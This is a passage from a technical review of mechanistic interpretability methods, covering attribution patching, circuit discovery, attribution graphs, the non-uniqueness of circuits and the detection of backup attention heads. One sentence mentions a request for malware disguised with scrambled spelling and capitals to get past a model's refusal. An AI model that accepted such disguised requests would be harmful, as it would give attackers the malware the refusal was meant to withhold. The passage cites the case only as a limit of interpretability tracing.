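Here δ is the change in the component and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to that component. The formula resembles the one for the interaction between a component and its bypass, δ_mᵀH̄δ_b, except that the same change appears on both sides, so it measures only how the output measure curves as one component changes. Adding the missing term therefore brings a gradient score closer to the exact patching score but does not account for interactions with other components.

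The correction takes one extra backward pass. When the change is large, Zhang and Wang split it into several smaller steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Gradient score | One correction | Five smaller corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
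| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Greater-Than | 7.4% | 0.6% | not measured |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works very well on some tasks but hardly helps on factual recall. In Pythia-410M, the change is too large for a single correction, which overshoots and more than doubles the error.

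Most of the error arises downstream of the component. Correcting a neuron's score using only the curvature of its own activation function produced errors above 750%, because that curvature has almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network. This may help explain the earlier finding by Baroni and colleagues that removing normalisation didn't make attribution patching significantly more accurate, since the downstream attention and MLP layers remain nonlinear.

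The plain scores can still be good enough for a shortlist. On IOI in GPT-2, they recovered 95% of the 20 most important heads. Zhang and Wang examine one miss most closely, head 4.11, which Wang and colleagues classified as a previous-token head. It ranks 7th by patching but 27th by gradient, because the gradient score underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moves it up to 12th.

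Zhang and Wang acknowledge that patching several components together adds terms for every pair. They omit these terms because the computation required grows with the square of the number of components. They add that the omission doesn't affect the ranking of individual components, which is true unless someone uses the ranking to choose a set of components.

### From scores to circuits

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits built from exact patching scores with circuits built from approximate scores on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The exact scores did not consistently produce more faithful circuits, which suggests that approximation is not the main problem.

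On IOI, the exact scores soon gave circuits with a faithfulness above 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were useless below 1,000 edges. EAP had given too low a score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, and its circuits of 100 and 200 edges contained so many disconnected heads that pruning left nothing, a problem EAP-IG avoided.

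In the hypernymy task, the model must supply a category, such as "gems" after "diamonds, and other". Circuits from EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness on this task at 2,000 edges, but circuits from exact scores did not. Hanna and colleagues suspect that EAP-IG may have left out heads that lower performance. They also note that scoring each edge independently may give a worse circuit than a search such as ACDC, even with no approximation error.

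EAP-IG seems to succeed because it is better than EAP at picking out the top 50 or so edges. Its scores also correlate better with the exact patching scores, but its total error in estimating them is about as large as EAP's.

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, found problems with exact scores when they tried to repair models that can't close nested parentheses. All four GPT-2 models they tested had 0% accuracy when a line of code needed four closing parentheses. The researchers amplified the top-ranked heads by factors of 1.1 to 2, comparing a ranking from activation patching with one based on how reliably a head's own output favours the right token.

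With the second ranking, amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100%. The patching ranking also worked in the models with more than a billion parameters, but in the three smaller GPT-2 models, amplifying as many as 60 heads didn't help. GPT-2 small did not improve much with either ranking. In GPT-2 medium, amplifying ten heads raised accuracy to about 100%, but adding five more that patching had identified at earlier positions in the prompt reduced it to 4%.

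Rai and colleagues assume that the final logit is the sum of the components' contributions. This is nearly true for what a head writes directly to the output, which is what their own ranking measures. But patching also picks out heads that work through other heads, and amplifying those heads changes what every later component computes. In this case, scores from single replacements were clearly a poor guide to the effect of changing many heads together. The result doesn't mean that the patching circuits were unfaithful, because amplifying a head is a different intervention from noising it.

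They also found redundancy in Pythia-6.9B, where amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough to bring accuracy to about 100%.

### Splitting activations into two parts

Contextual decomposition scores components without gradients or patching. Hsu and colleagues split a head's output into a "relevant" part β, which is its deviation from the average over some set of prompts, and an "irrelevant" part γ, which is the average itself. They carry both parts forward through the network. At each step, a term that contains only relevant parts stays relevant, and everything else becomes irrelevant. An attention score is a query times a key, so it splits into

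relevant: β_q β_k

irrelevant: β_q γ_k + γ_q β_k + γ_q γ_k

The relevant and irrelevant parts always add up to the model's real activation, but the method assumes that mixed terms, the products of a relevant part and an irrelevant one, count as irrelevant. Suppose that the query is 1 + 1 and the key is 1 + 2, with the relevant part first. The attention score is 2 × 3 = 6, and the method counts only 1 × 1 = 1 of it as relevant. Removing the relevant parts would lower the score by 4, to 1 × 2 = 2, because it would also remove the mixed terms, which add up to 3.

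The same rule applies when attention weights multiply values. An S-inhibition head changes how much the name movers attend to "Mary" but not the value at that position. Under this rule, its influence on how much of "Mary" they copy is a mixed term and therefore irrelevant.

In practice the method did better than this suggests. On IOI, Greater-Than and a task about code documentation, it separated the heads in the hand-built circuits from other heads with an average ROC AUC of 97%, where guessing would give 50%. It ran in seconds and was especially good at finding the negative and backup name movers. It reached full faithfulness with fewer heads than EAP, although the hand-built circuits did better than both at the same size. Part of the success may come from the rest of the procedure, which ranks heads by the size of β relative to γ, ignoring its sign, and then prunes the circuit by testing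 its performance.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, took a different approach at the AI company Anthropic. They rebuild the model so that the effects they want to trace really are linear, at least on one prompt. There are three stages:

1. **Train a cross-layer transcoder.** This is a large set of features that learns to imitate the MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, switches on if its input passes a threshold, and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Training keeps the number of active features small.
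2. **Build a replacement model.** The features take the place of all the MLP layers, and the attention layers stay as they were.
3. **Adapt it to one prompt.** The researchers freeze the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their values from the original model. They also add back whatever the features failed to reconstruct, as "error nodes".

With attention weights and divisors frozen, the heads and normalisation are linear, and the features have absorbed the nonlinearity of the MLP layers. What one feature sends to another is then a plain product:

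edge = activation of the source × a weight that is fixed for this prompt

An attribution graph shows the edges from the prompt's tokens through the active features to the output. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input.

Edges add up to a feature's input, but the effects of removing its sources may not add up once that input passes through a threshold. Suppose that a feature outputs its input when the input exceeds 2 and outputs 0 otherwise, and that it receives 1.5 from each of two sources. The edges correctly add up to 3. Removing either source leaves an input of 1.5, which switches the feature off, so removing one source lowers the activation by 3, the same as removing both. The edges show how much each source contributed to the input, but not that the feature needs both sources to switch on.

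Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute value of each edge, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, multiply the edges along each path, and add up the results to get an influence score. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour. If two strong routes cancel, both survive, but the influence score doesn't distinguish them from routes that reinforce each other.

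### How well the replacement matches the original

Before the adaptation to a single prompt, the best replacement for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. The test left out easy cases by using only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. After the adaptation, the error nodes guarantee that the outputs match exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

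Ameisen and colleagues therefore test their graphs by intervening on the original model. They usually reverse the sign of the activation of a group of related features, then check whether the downstream features and the output change as the graph predicts. In one test, they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, the sum 36 + 59. The graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit pathway but left the size mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95, as expected if it had added 9 to 9. But suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, when the same reasoning predicts 92.

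Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the upstream feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention (a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between predicted and actual changes), but the errors compounded over later layers. The predicted sizes of the effects were less accurate than their predicted directions, which Ameisen and colleagues suspect is due to the missing normalisation.

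They call this validation very coarse. Most tests change whole groups of features, look mainly at the direction of the effect, and use whichever range of layers gives the largest effect. The main interventions also keep the attention weights at their original values, as the graphs do, so they can't detect errors that come from ignoring changes in attention.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Induction is the simplest example of what attribution graphs miss by leaving out how attention weights are computed. When a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally". This is correct but explains very little. The interesting step is that a head attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came just before it, and that step happens in the attention weights. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question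 about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph connects the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options but omits how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless".

They propose attributing attention scores to pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. This would restore the product term that a list of single effects leaves out. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and the relevant behaviour may also be spread over several heads.

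Error nodes can also hide a mechanism, because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from.

Finally, the graphs show only active features, but a feature can also matter because something has suppressed it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that represent known people suppress "can't answer" features, so explaining why the model gives an answer requires explaining why the "can't answer" features are inactive. An inactive backup would also be missing from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active, which would mean going back to removing features and checking which others become active.

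## Does a subgraph that reproduces the output identify the mechanism?

A circuit that passes a faithfulness test can produce the behaviour when researchers ablate everything else. To identify the mechanism, the test would also have to rule out every circuit that works differently.

Redundancy is one reason why it doesn't. For the OR receiver, min(A + B, 1), a circuit with either input alone is perfectly faithful. But rivals can also pass in a model that does nothing except add. Suppose that three components contribute +3, +1 and −1 to the logit difference, and nothing when corrupted:

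| Components kept | Logit difference | Normalised faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 1 |
| +3 only | 3 | 1 |
| +3 and +1 | 4 | 1.33 |
| +3 and −1 | 2 | 0.67 |

The one-component circuit gets a perfect score because the effects of the two components it omits cancel. Adding the +1 component makes the circuit more complete but raises its output to a third above the full model's. An IOI circuit that omits the negative name movers can also exceed the full model's output.

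### Every explanation of a small network

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model that would pass, but it is possible in a tiny network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They ran every subgraph with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates whose values matched the activations, and found 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

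We can see where such numbers come from by looking at a single neuron that adds two binary inputs, giving a value of 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any value above 0 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on". Both labels fit its activations, and each can be part of a consistent interpretation of the whole circuit if the later neurons fit too.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for where the network implements it. To test a match between gates in the algorithm and groups of neurons, they set a gate to the value it takes on a different input, made the matching change to the neurons, and required the two outputs to agree every time. They tried two of the 56 XOR formulas within the depth they allowed on this network and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each formula.

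The 85 circuits are not 85 different mechanisms, because the count doesn't require circuits to be minimal, and adding a useless edge to a circuit produces another one. Some of the 45,543 readings may also be different simplifications of one computation, since a neuron that carries a sum is neither an OR gate nor an AND gate. The two formulas are harder to explain away, since both passed a test with interventions. But that test changes only the neurons that a formula uses, so a formula can pass without accounting for the others.

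As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced both counts, up to about four gates, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. These results are hard to extrapolate to language models, which are far larger but also have far more to do. In a somewhat bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

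### The same search on different prompts

In a language model, researchers can at least repeat a search and see whether the circuit changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, mainly with EAP-IG, which scores edges using integrated gradients. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than. In each case they made 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, and reran the whole search on each one. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts.

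Overlap here is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.799 | 0.150 |

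Two circuits of the same size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Surprisingly, resampling old prompts changed the circuits more than new datasets did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust even though individual edges fluctuate. The rows aren't fully comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, and circuits for that task had some of the highest errors.

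Part of the instability comes from the model itself. In exact measurements on GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. With the gradient estimates of plain EAP, it often exceeded the mean. An average over a limited set of prompts is therefore uncertain, and a cut-off can turn small changes in that average into missing or extra edges.

The circuit found also depends on the search settings. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of seven settings gave circuits with almost the same error, 0.19 or 0.20, but their overlap with the most typical circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1. The IOI results are weaker evidence, even though overlap fell as low as 0.071, because those circuits were tiny and their outputs disagreed with the model's on at least 69% of prompts. Differences between circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour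 can't show whether faithful circuits are unique.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability. More prompts can reduce sampling noise, but no amount of data can distinguish two circuits that satisfy the criterion equally well. Their experiments measure instability, which is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it. They tentatively propose that a circuit should have a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples to be called stable. This index would be useful to report, but a stable circuit can still be incomplete, for instance if a greedy search drops the same input of an OR gate every time.

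### Different edges, similar function

The model may be doing the same thing even if two searches return different edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C again, and the model should answer D. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They produced 75 circuits by running ACDC three times for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

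At first the circuits looked specialised. In Pythia-1.4B, pairs of circuits from the same band had a mean Jaccard index of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for pairs from different bands, a small but statistically reliable difference. Circuits found on rarer tokens also reached 92.1% accuracy on common tokens, while circuits found on common tokens reached only 71.7% on rarer ones.

To see whether the differences in structure mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues used three main tests:

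- **Transfer.** They started with the edges shared by all five conditions and added the edges specific to one band. In Pythia-1.4B this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the band itself.
- **A common core.** Edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the fully shared edges and the whole circuit, in every model above 70 million parameters.
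- **Interchange.** They replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band. In the same four models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from one band.

They also checked that the method could detect a real difference by training small transformers in which one token at the start of the prompt determines whether the model copies from the prompt or recalls a memorised answer. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models again found broad transfer between frequency bands.

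This is good evidence that low edge overlap doesn't imply different mechanisms. The "one mechanism" of the paper's title is harder to establish. The gains in the transfer test equal the whole gap between the fully shared edges and the full circuit, although the paper reports elsewhere that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The added edges therefore probably included many that several bands share, which would make broad transfer less surprising. The interchange test worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. The residual stream may already contain the answer by then, in which case swapping it would change the output however the model computed the answer. In the text, Bayat Makou and colleagues make the more careful claim that they found no reliable evidence of different computations.

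The results suggest that the circuits vary because the search is noisy and because many subgraphs satisfy its criterion. They leave open whether the model itself has separate working routes that can replace each other. Showing that it does would require targeted ablations of several of the circuits.

The study also doesn't establish what happens in circuits built from features. Its nodes are whole attention heads and MLP layers, and it keeps or removes each edge at all token positions together. Two bands could use the same head for different features, and the graph would not show the difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which the same IOI name mover carries different signals for different prompt templates. Splitting heads into features might remove some ambiguity, but Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test this.

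Feature circuits can also introduce their own errors. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines the kind of features used in attribution graphs. In a Boolean toy model with a known circuit, the transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that produced the same behaviour. An additive explanation can therefore match the output of a mechanism that works in stages.

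### Errors that cancel

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests more detailed hypotheses. A hypothesis specifies what each part of the model computes, and therefore which inputs should be interchangeable at that part. Researchers swap in activations from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, making all the swaps at once, and compare the model's average loss before and after. If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should stay the same.

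It can also stay the same when the hypothesis is wrong. In an example from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a model is supposed to add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always +1 or −1. The model adds all of them and then wrongly adds another 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that it ignores the last number. To test this, we replace the last number with one from another list, which has four equally likely outcomes:

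| Last number | Replacement | Error before | Error after | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | +1 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The average error is 2 both before and after the swaps, so the false hypothesis passes perfectly, even though the swaps changed the output half the time. It passes only because the model was already wrong, since without the extra 2 the average error would have risen from 0 to 1. The model is a plain sum, so interactions did not cause the test's failure to reject the hypothesis.

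Comparing the two outputs example by example would catch it, since the average size of the change is 1. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make this kind of comparison when they measure the unexplained effect in path patching. One commenter on the post objects that the average is sometimes what researchers want to explain, and that an explanation shouldn't have to reproduce random noise. Another points out that something with no net effect on one dataset may matter on the next. The second view seems right if the aim is to identify the mechanism.

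A search that chooses what to ablate can also exploit cancellation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with most of their weights set to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, and pruned them to isolate circuits for simple tasks. Drori (2026) repeated the approach with small two-layer models in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. The circuits were usually smaller than in ordinary models and looked easy to interpret.

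Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods", the right answer was "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

A reply to the post suggests that in a large graph, a search can choose which nodes to ablate so that the remaining effects produce almost any result. For example, suppose two components contribute +2 and −2 to the score for "when" on prompts with female names. Their effects cancel, but a circuit that keeps only the first will favour "when".

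Even on sensible tasks, some pruned circuits did not work like the original model. In one, a head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every token, and the circuit made up for this by using only values that were large at names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One that was active on male names in the full model responded to female names in the circuit, with the opposite sign.

Pruned circuits failed most clearly on new prompts. Drori pruned the model on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two names always had opposite genders. A circuit can choose the right pronoun in these sentences by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. On new prompts where both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it can't have relied on the second method. Yet many of the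 77 pruning runs that reached a low loss produced circuits that used only that method, and these circuits failed on the new prompts.

Normalisation contributes to the problem because it amplifies whatever pruning leaves, as it does in self-repair. When Drori froze the normalisation divisors at their original values, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These larger circuits generalised better in one model but worse in a smaller one, so normalisation isn't the only cause.

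As Drori stresses, these results are about the pruning method, and they don't rule out weight-sparse training. Drori replaced pruned nodes with zeros, while Gao and colleagues used averages. Averages might have produced more faithful circuits, but the circuit for the pronoun task would have had about 100 nodes. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tries to explain individual weights over the whole training distribution instead of pruning for one task.

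### What a faithfulness score depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation method had large effects on faithfulness scores. They concluded that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it.

Bayat Makou and colleagues later compared testing a circuit with only its own edges and testing it with every edge that leaves one of its components. The second, looser test raised the accuracy of the fully shared edges by 0.22 in Pythia-70M and by 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B. In the larger model, this made edges that could do very little alone appear nearly sufficient for the task.

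*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adds confidence intervals that remain valid even if researchers check the results repeatedly and stop when they like them. Its experiments also show how much a score depends on the severity of the test. One compressed image classifier agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

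On IOI in GPT-2 small, Asiaee tested five circuits with between 3 and 13 heads. Restoring any of them in a corrupted run recovered 0.959 to 0.972 of the clean behaviour, with a margin of error of about 0.005. The estimates are precise, but they barely distinguish three name movers from a circuit four times as large. One reason is that restoring the name movers also restores what earlier heads contributed to them. The score is also capped at 1, so it can't show when a circuit outperforms the model. Asiaee acknowledges that better estimates don't solve the problem of identification.

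### When several explanations are acceptable

One reply is that explanations don't need to be unique if they are useful. Méloux and colleagues compare having multiple explanations to having both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same experimental predictions. On this view, a researcher can use any explanation that predicts the model's behaviour and helps control it.

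This is convincing as long as the explanations predict the same result for every intervention that matters. The two circuits for min(A + B, 1) predict the same output for the intact model, but someone who believes the circuit with only A will wrongly expect removing A to destroy the behaviour. Drori's circuits don't even match the model's behaviour on new prompts. Non-uniqueness is therefore harmless only for a stated set of interventions, and an ordinary faithfulness test covers only one intervention.

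Stricter tests can reduce the number of rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to include a justification for anything it omits.

Another option, from a reply to Drori's post, is to let an adversary choose which of the excluded nodes to ablate. If those nodes don't matter, no choice should make the output worse. In the example with contributions of +3, +1 and −1, ablating only the +1 component lowers the output from 3 to 2, which shows that the one-component circuit leaves out something that matters. The adversary needs some limits, since it could otherwise exploit noise to break a faithful circuit.

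This kind of adversary doesn't detect redundancy. If the circuit is A alone, the output of min(A + B, 1) stays at 1 whether or not the adversary ablates B. The completeness test of Wang and colleagues detects redundancy only if researchers choose the right components to remove.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models share an interpretation without having to identify that interpretation. For each model, they create variants by changing components that seem irrelevant to the task, then check whether the internal representations of one model's variants are distinguishable from those of the other model's variants. The score is near 1 if the representations are indistinguishable.

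The method was calibrated on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Variants of the same algorithm scored highly against each other, while sorting-based algorithms scored only 0.01 against counting-based ones. On IOI, average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between them, in line with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. Comparing representations can therefore distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour. But for the language models, the method relies on published circuits to decide which components are irrelevant. If those circuits omit a backup component, a variant could be less equivalent than it seems.

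Additivity would remove only some of these problems. If every effect added, each component would make one fixed contribution for a given pair of prompts, whatever else a researcher removed. The two circuits for min(A + B, 1) could not both reproduce the output perfectly, and no substitute could mask the effect of removing a component. But contributions could still cancel, averages over prompts would still be noisy, and edges with effects close to the cut-off would still enter and leave the circuit.

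Loose criteria therefore explain the causal scrubbing example and mostly explain Drori's circuits, where normalisation also contributes. The resampling results are probably due more to sampling and cut-offs than to interactions, although interactions could be one reason an edge's effect varies so much between prompts. In the XOR network, non-additivity is unavoidable because XOR isn't additive, but loose rules for labelling neurons inflate the count.

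The copying circuits are harder to classify. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked edges with EAP-IG, 59–84% of the band-specific edges fell below the cut-off for a circuit of the same size. Many may be weak edges that ACDC happened to keep. Others may belong to routes that can replace each other. If so, removing two of these routes together should do more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one separately.

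## Which methods measure interactions, and at what cost?

The surest way to find every interaction is to patch every set of components, which takes 2ⁿ model runs for n components on each pair of prompts. Ten heads need 1,024 runs, and each additional head doubles the number. Testing only pairs of heads requires 10,296 joint tests for the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, but misses effects that appear only when three or more heads change.

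Practical methods test far fewer sets, and each one needs something from the researcher in return:

| Method | What the researcher supplies | Runs per prompt pair | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch every set | a short list of components | 2ⁿ | anything not on the list |
| Noise and denoise each component | two cut-offs | about 2n | effects that need several changes at once |
| Conditional co-ablation | a set to remove first | about 2n | interactions that don't involve that set |
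| JuntaLearner | training settings | a fixed budget, whatever n is | which components interact with which |
| Patch random sets and fit a model | an assumption about which interactions are likely | hundreds or thousands | interactions that break the assumption |

Testing a suspected interaction between two groups of components takes only three ablations: each group alone, then both together. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) does this for induction in six models from three families. It ablates five known induction heads, then the other heads in the larger community that contains them, then the whole community. The separate effects don't add up to the joint effect, which the paper attributes to redundancy. This method can't identify which groups to test.

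### Noising and denoising together

Chen and colleagues, who sorted edges into AND, OR and ADDER by comparing a noising circuit with a denoising one, also combine the two directions into a single search. It looks for the circuit that minimises

distance from the clean output when the other edges are noised + distance from the corrupted output when the other edges are denoised

In the first term, only the circuit carries clean values, which should be enough to produce the clean output. The second term swaps clean and corrupted. Existing searches need few changes to use both terms, though the computation roughly doubles. ACDC tests each edge in both directions, EAP takes gradients from both prompts, and Edge Pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep, minimises the sum of the two terms directly.

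For the toy receivers, an input's noising and denoising effects add up to 1 whether the receiver is OR, AND or ADDER. A search that uses both directions therefore finds all the inputs, but only the separate effects show which receiver they belong to.

Chen and colleagues tested the combined circuits in GPT-2 small on IOI, Greater-Than and an agreement task, with 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The gap was largest for EAP, which finds no OR edges by noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less across random seeds. Over 30 seeds on IOI, with 5,000 edges, pairs of noising circuits differed by about 127 more edges than pairs of combined circuits with ACDC, and by about 510 more with Edge Pruning. We would expect noising circuits to vary more if noising keeps an arbitrary edge from each OR gate.

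The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits and more faithful than the denoising circuits. This is slightly surprising, because substitute edges take up room in a circuit of fixed size without improving its faithfulness.

Testing edges one at a time in both directions still misses the five majority voters, because each one scores zero in both. A greedy search would drop the first two voters it tests and keep the other three.

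### Removing one set before testing the rest

A backup shows itself once the component it replaces is gone. In July 2026, Gong and colleagues turned this into a method called conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies a primary set, such as the three IOI name movers. The method ablates every other head twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary set removed, and ranks the heads by

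growth = size of the head's effect with the primary set removed − size of its effect in the intact model

The size of an effect is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its original probability. It therefore covers the whole output, not only the two names.

Taking the difference matters because some heads are important in both conditions. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal would put those heads near the top, even though they aren't backups.

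Removing the primary set first also matters because, as Gong and colleagues proved, single-component scores from the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. After the removal, only the backup has an effect when ablated.

A second proof shows that the change in a head's effect when the primary set is removed equals the sum of all the interactions between that head and members of the set in the expansion of joint effects. With three name movers, there are seven such interactions: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. Conditional co-ablation measures only their total, so it can't show which name mover a backup responds to, and interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

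Growth can also miss a change of role, because variance ignores sign. Head 11.2 goes from lowering the logit difference to raising it once the name movers are removed. Its squared effect on the logit difference falls from 0.13 to 0.06, so its growth would be negative if measured on the logit difference alone. The actual score could still detect the change through the head's effects on other tokens.

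### How well conditional co-ablation finds backups

The IOI test measures how well the method ranks the eight documented backup heads above the other 133 heads. The score, ROC AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Ranking | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Effect after the removal only | 0.758 |
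| AtP\*, the best score for single heads in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Conditional co-ablation with the wrong primary set | 0.40 |

For the last row, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets didn't reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is damaged.

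Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions. Using AtP\* estimates in both conditions, instead of real ablations, gives an AUC of 0.938. More surprisingly, ranking heads by co-activation, which looks for heads that are active together and removes nothing, reaches 0.93. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only scores that treat each head in isolation. But the gap between 0.941 and 0.665 overstates how much one has to damage the model to find these particular backups. Co-activation did worse when Gong and colleagues compared the effects of knocking out the heads that each method chose.

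They also added the top eight heads to an incomplete circuit and measured how closely its response to losing the name movers matched the full model's. The mismatch fell from 0.47 to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit and 0.50 after adding random heads. Ranking by effect after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18, but knocking out the heads selected this way had an effect much less like that of knocking out the documented backups. A circuit can evidently match the model's response without containing the same backups. This test of completeness is narrower than the one Wang and colleagues proposed, since it removes only one set of heads.

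The tests on eight models outside the GPT-2 family used induction circuits. The selected heads always beat random heads, but they beat the next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight models. The second comparison is more demanding because a researcher without this method would probably add the next-strongest heads.

Conditional co-ablation takes little compute. GPT-2 small needs 284 runs per prompt, and scoring it on 48 prompts took 5.7 seconds on one GPU. Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 heads, took six minutes. Finding the primary set may take more compute, since redundancy can hide its members too. For IOI, denoising would have supplied a good primary set, because it ranks the three name movers first.

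### Pinning downstream components

In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried to account for interactions without a primary set. One idea was to use witnesses, the variables held fixed in the case of Suzy and Billy. Here the witnesses are components downstream of the patched ones, held at their values on the starting prompt.

In the earlier example of a hidden backup, Y = P + max(0, b − 2P), P and b are both 1. Corrupting P to 0 doesn't change the output, because the second term rises from 0 to 1. If we pin the second term at 0, corrupting P lowers the output from 1 to 0. Researchers rarely know which components to pin, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average P's effect over random choices of components. Pinning the second term half the time would give P an average effect of 0.5.

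In the IOI circuit, this averaging ranks the name movers above their backups, with scores of 1.16 and 0.60. Without it, the scores are 0.14 and 0.74. The new order fits the usual account, in which the name movers normally do the copying. But deleting the name movers from a model that is running normally still causes a drop of only 0.14, because nothing holds the backups fixed.

### Learning which sets to test

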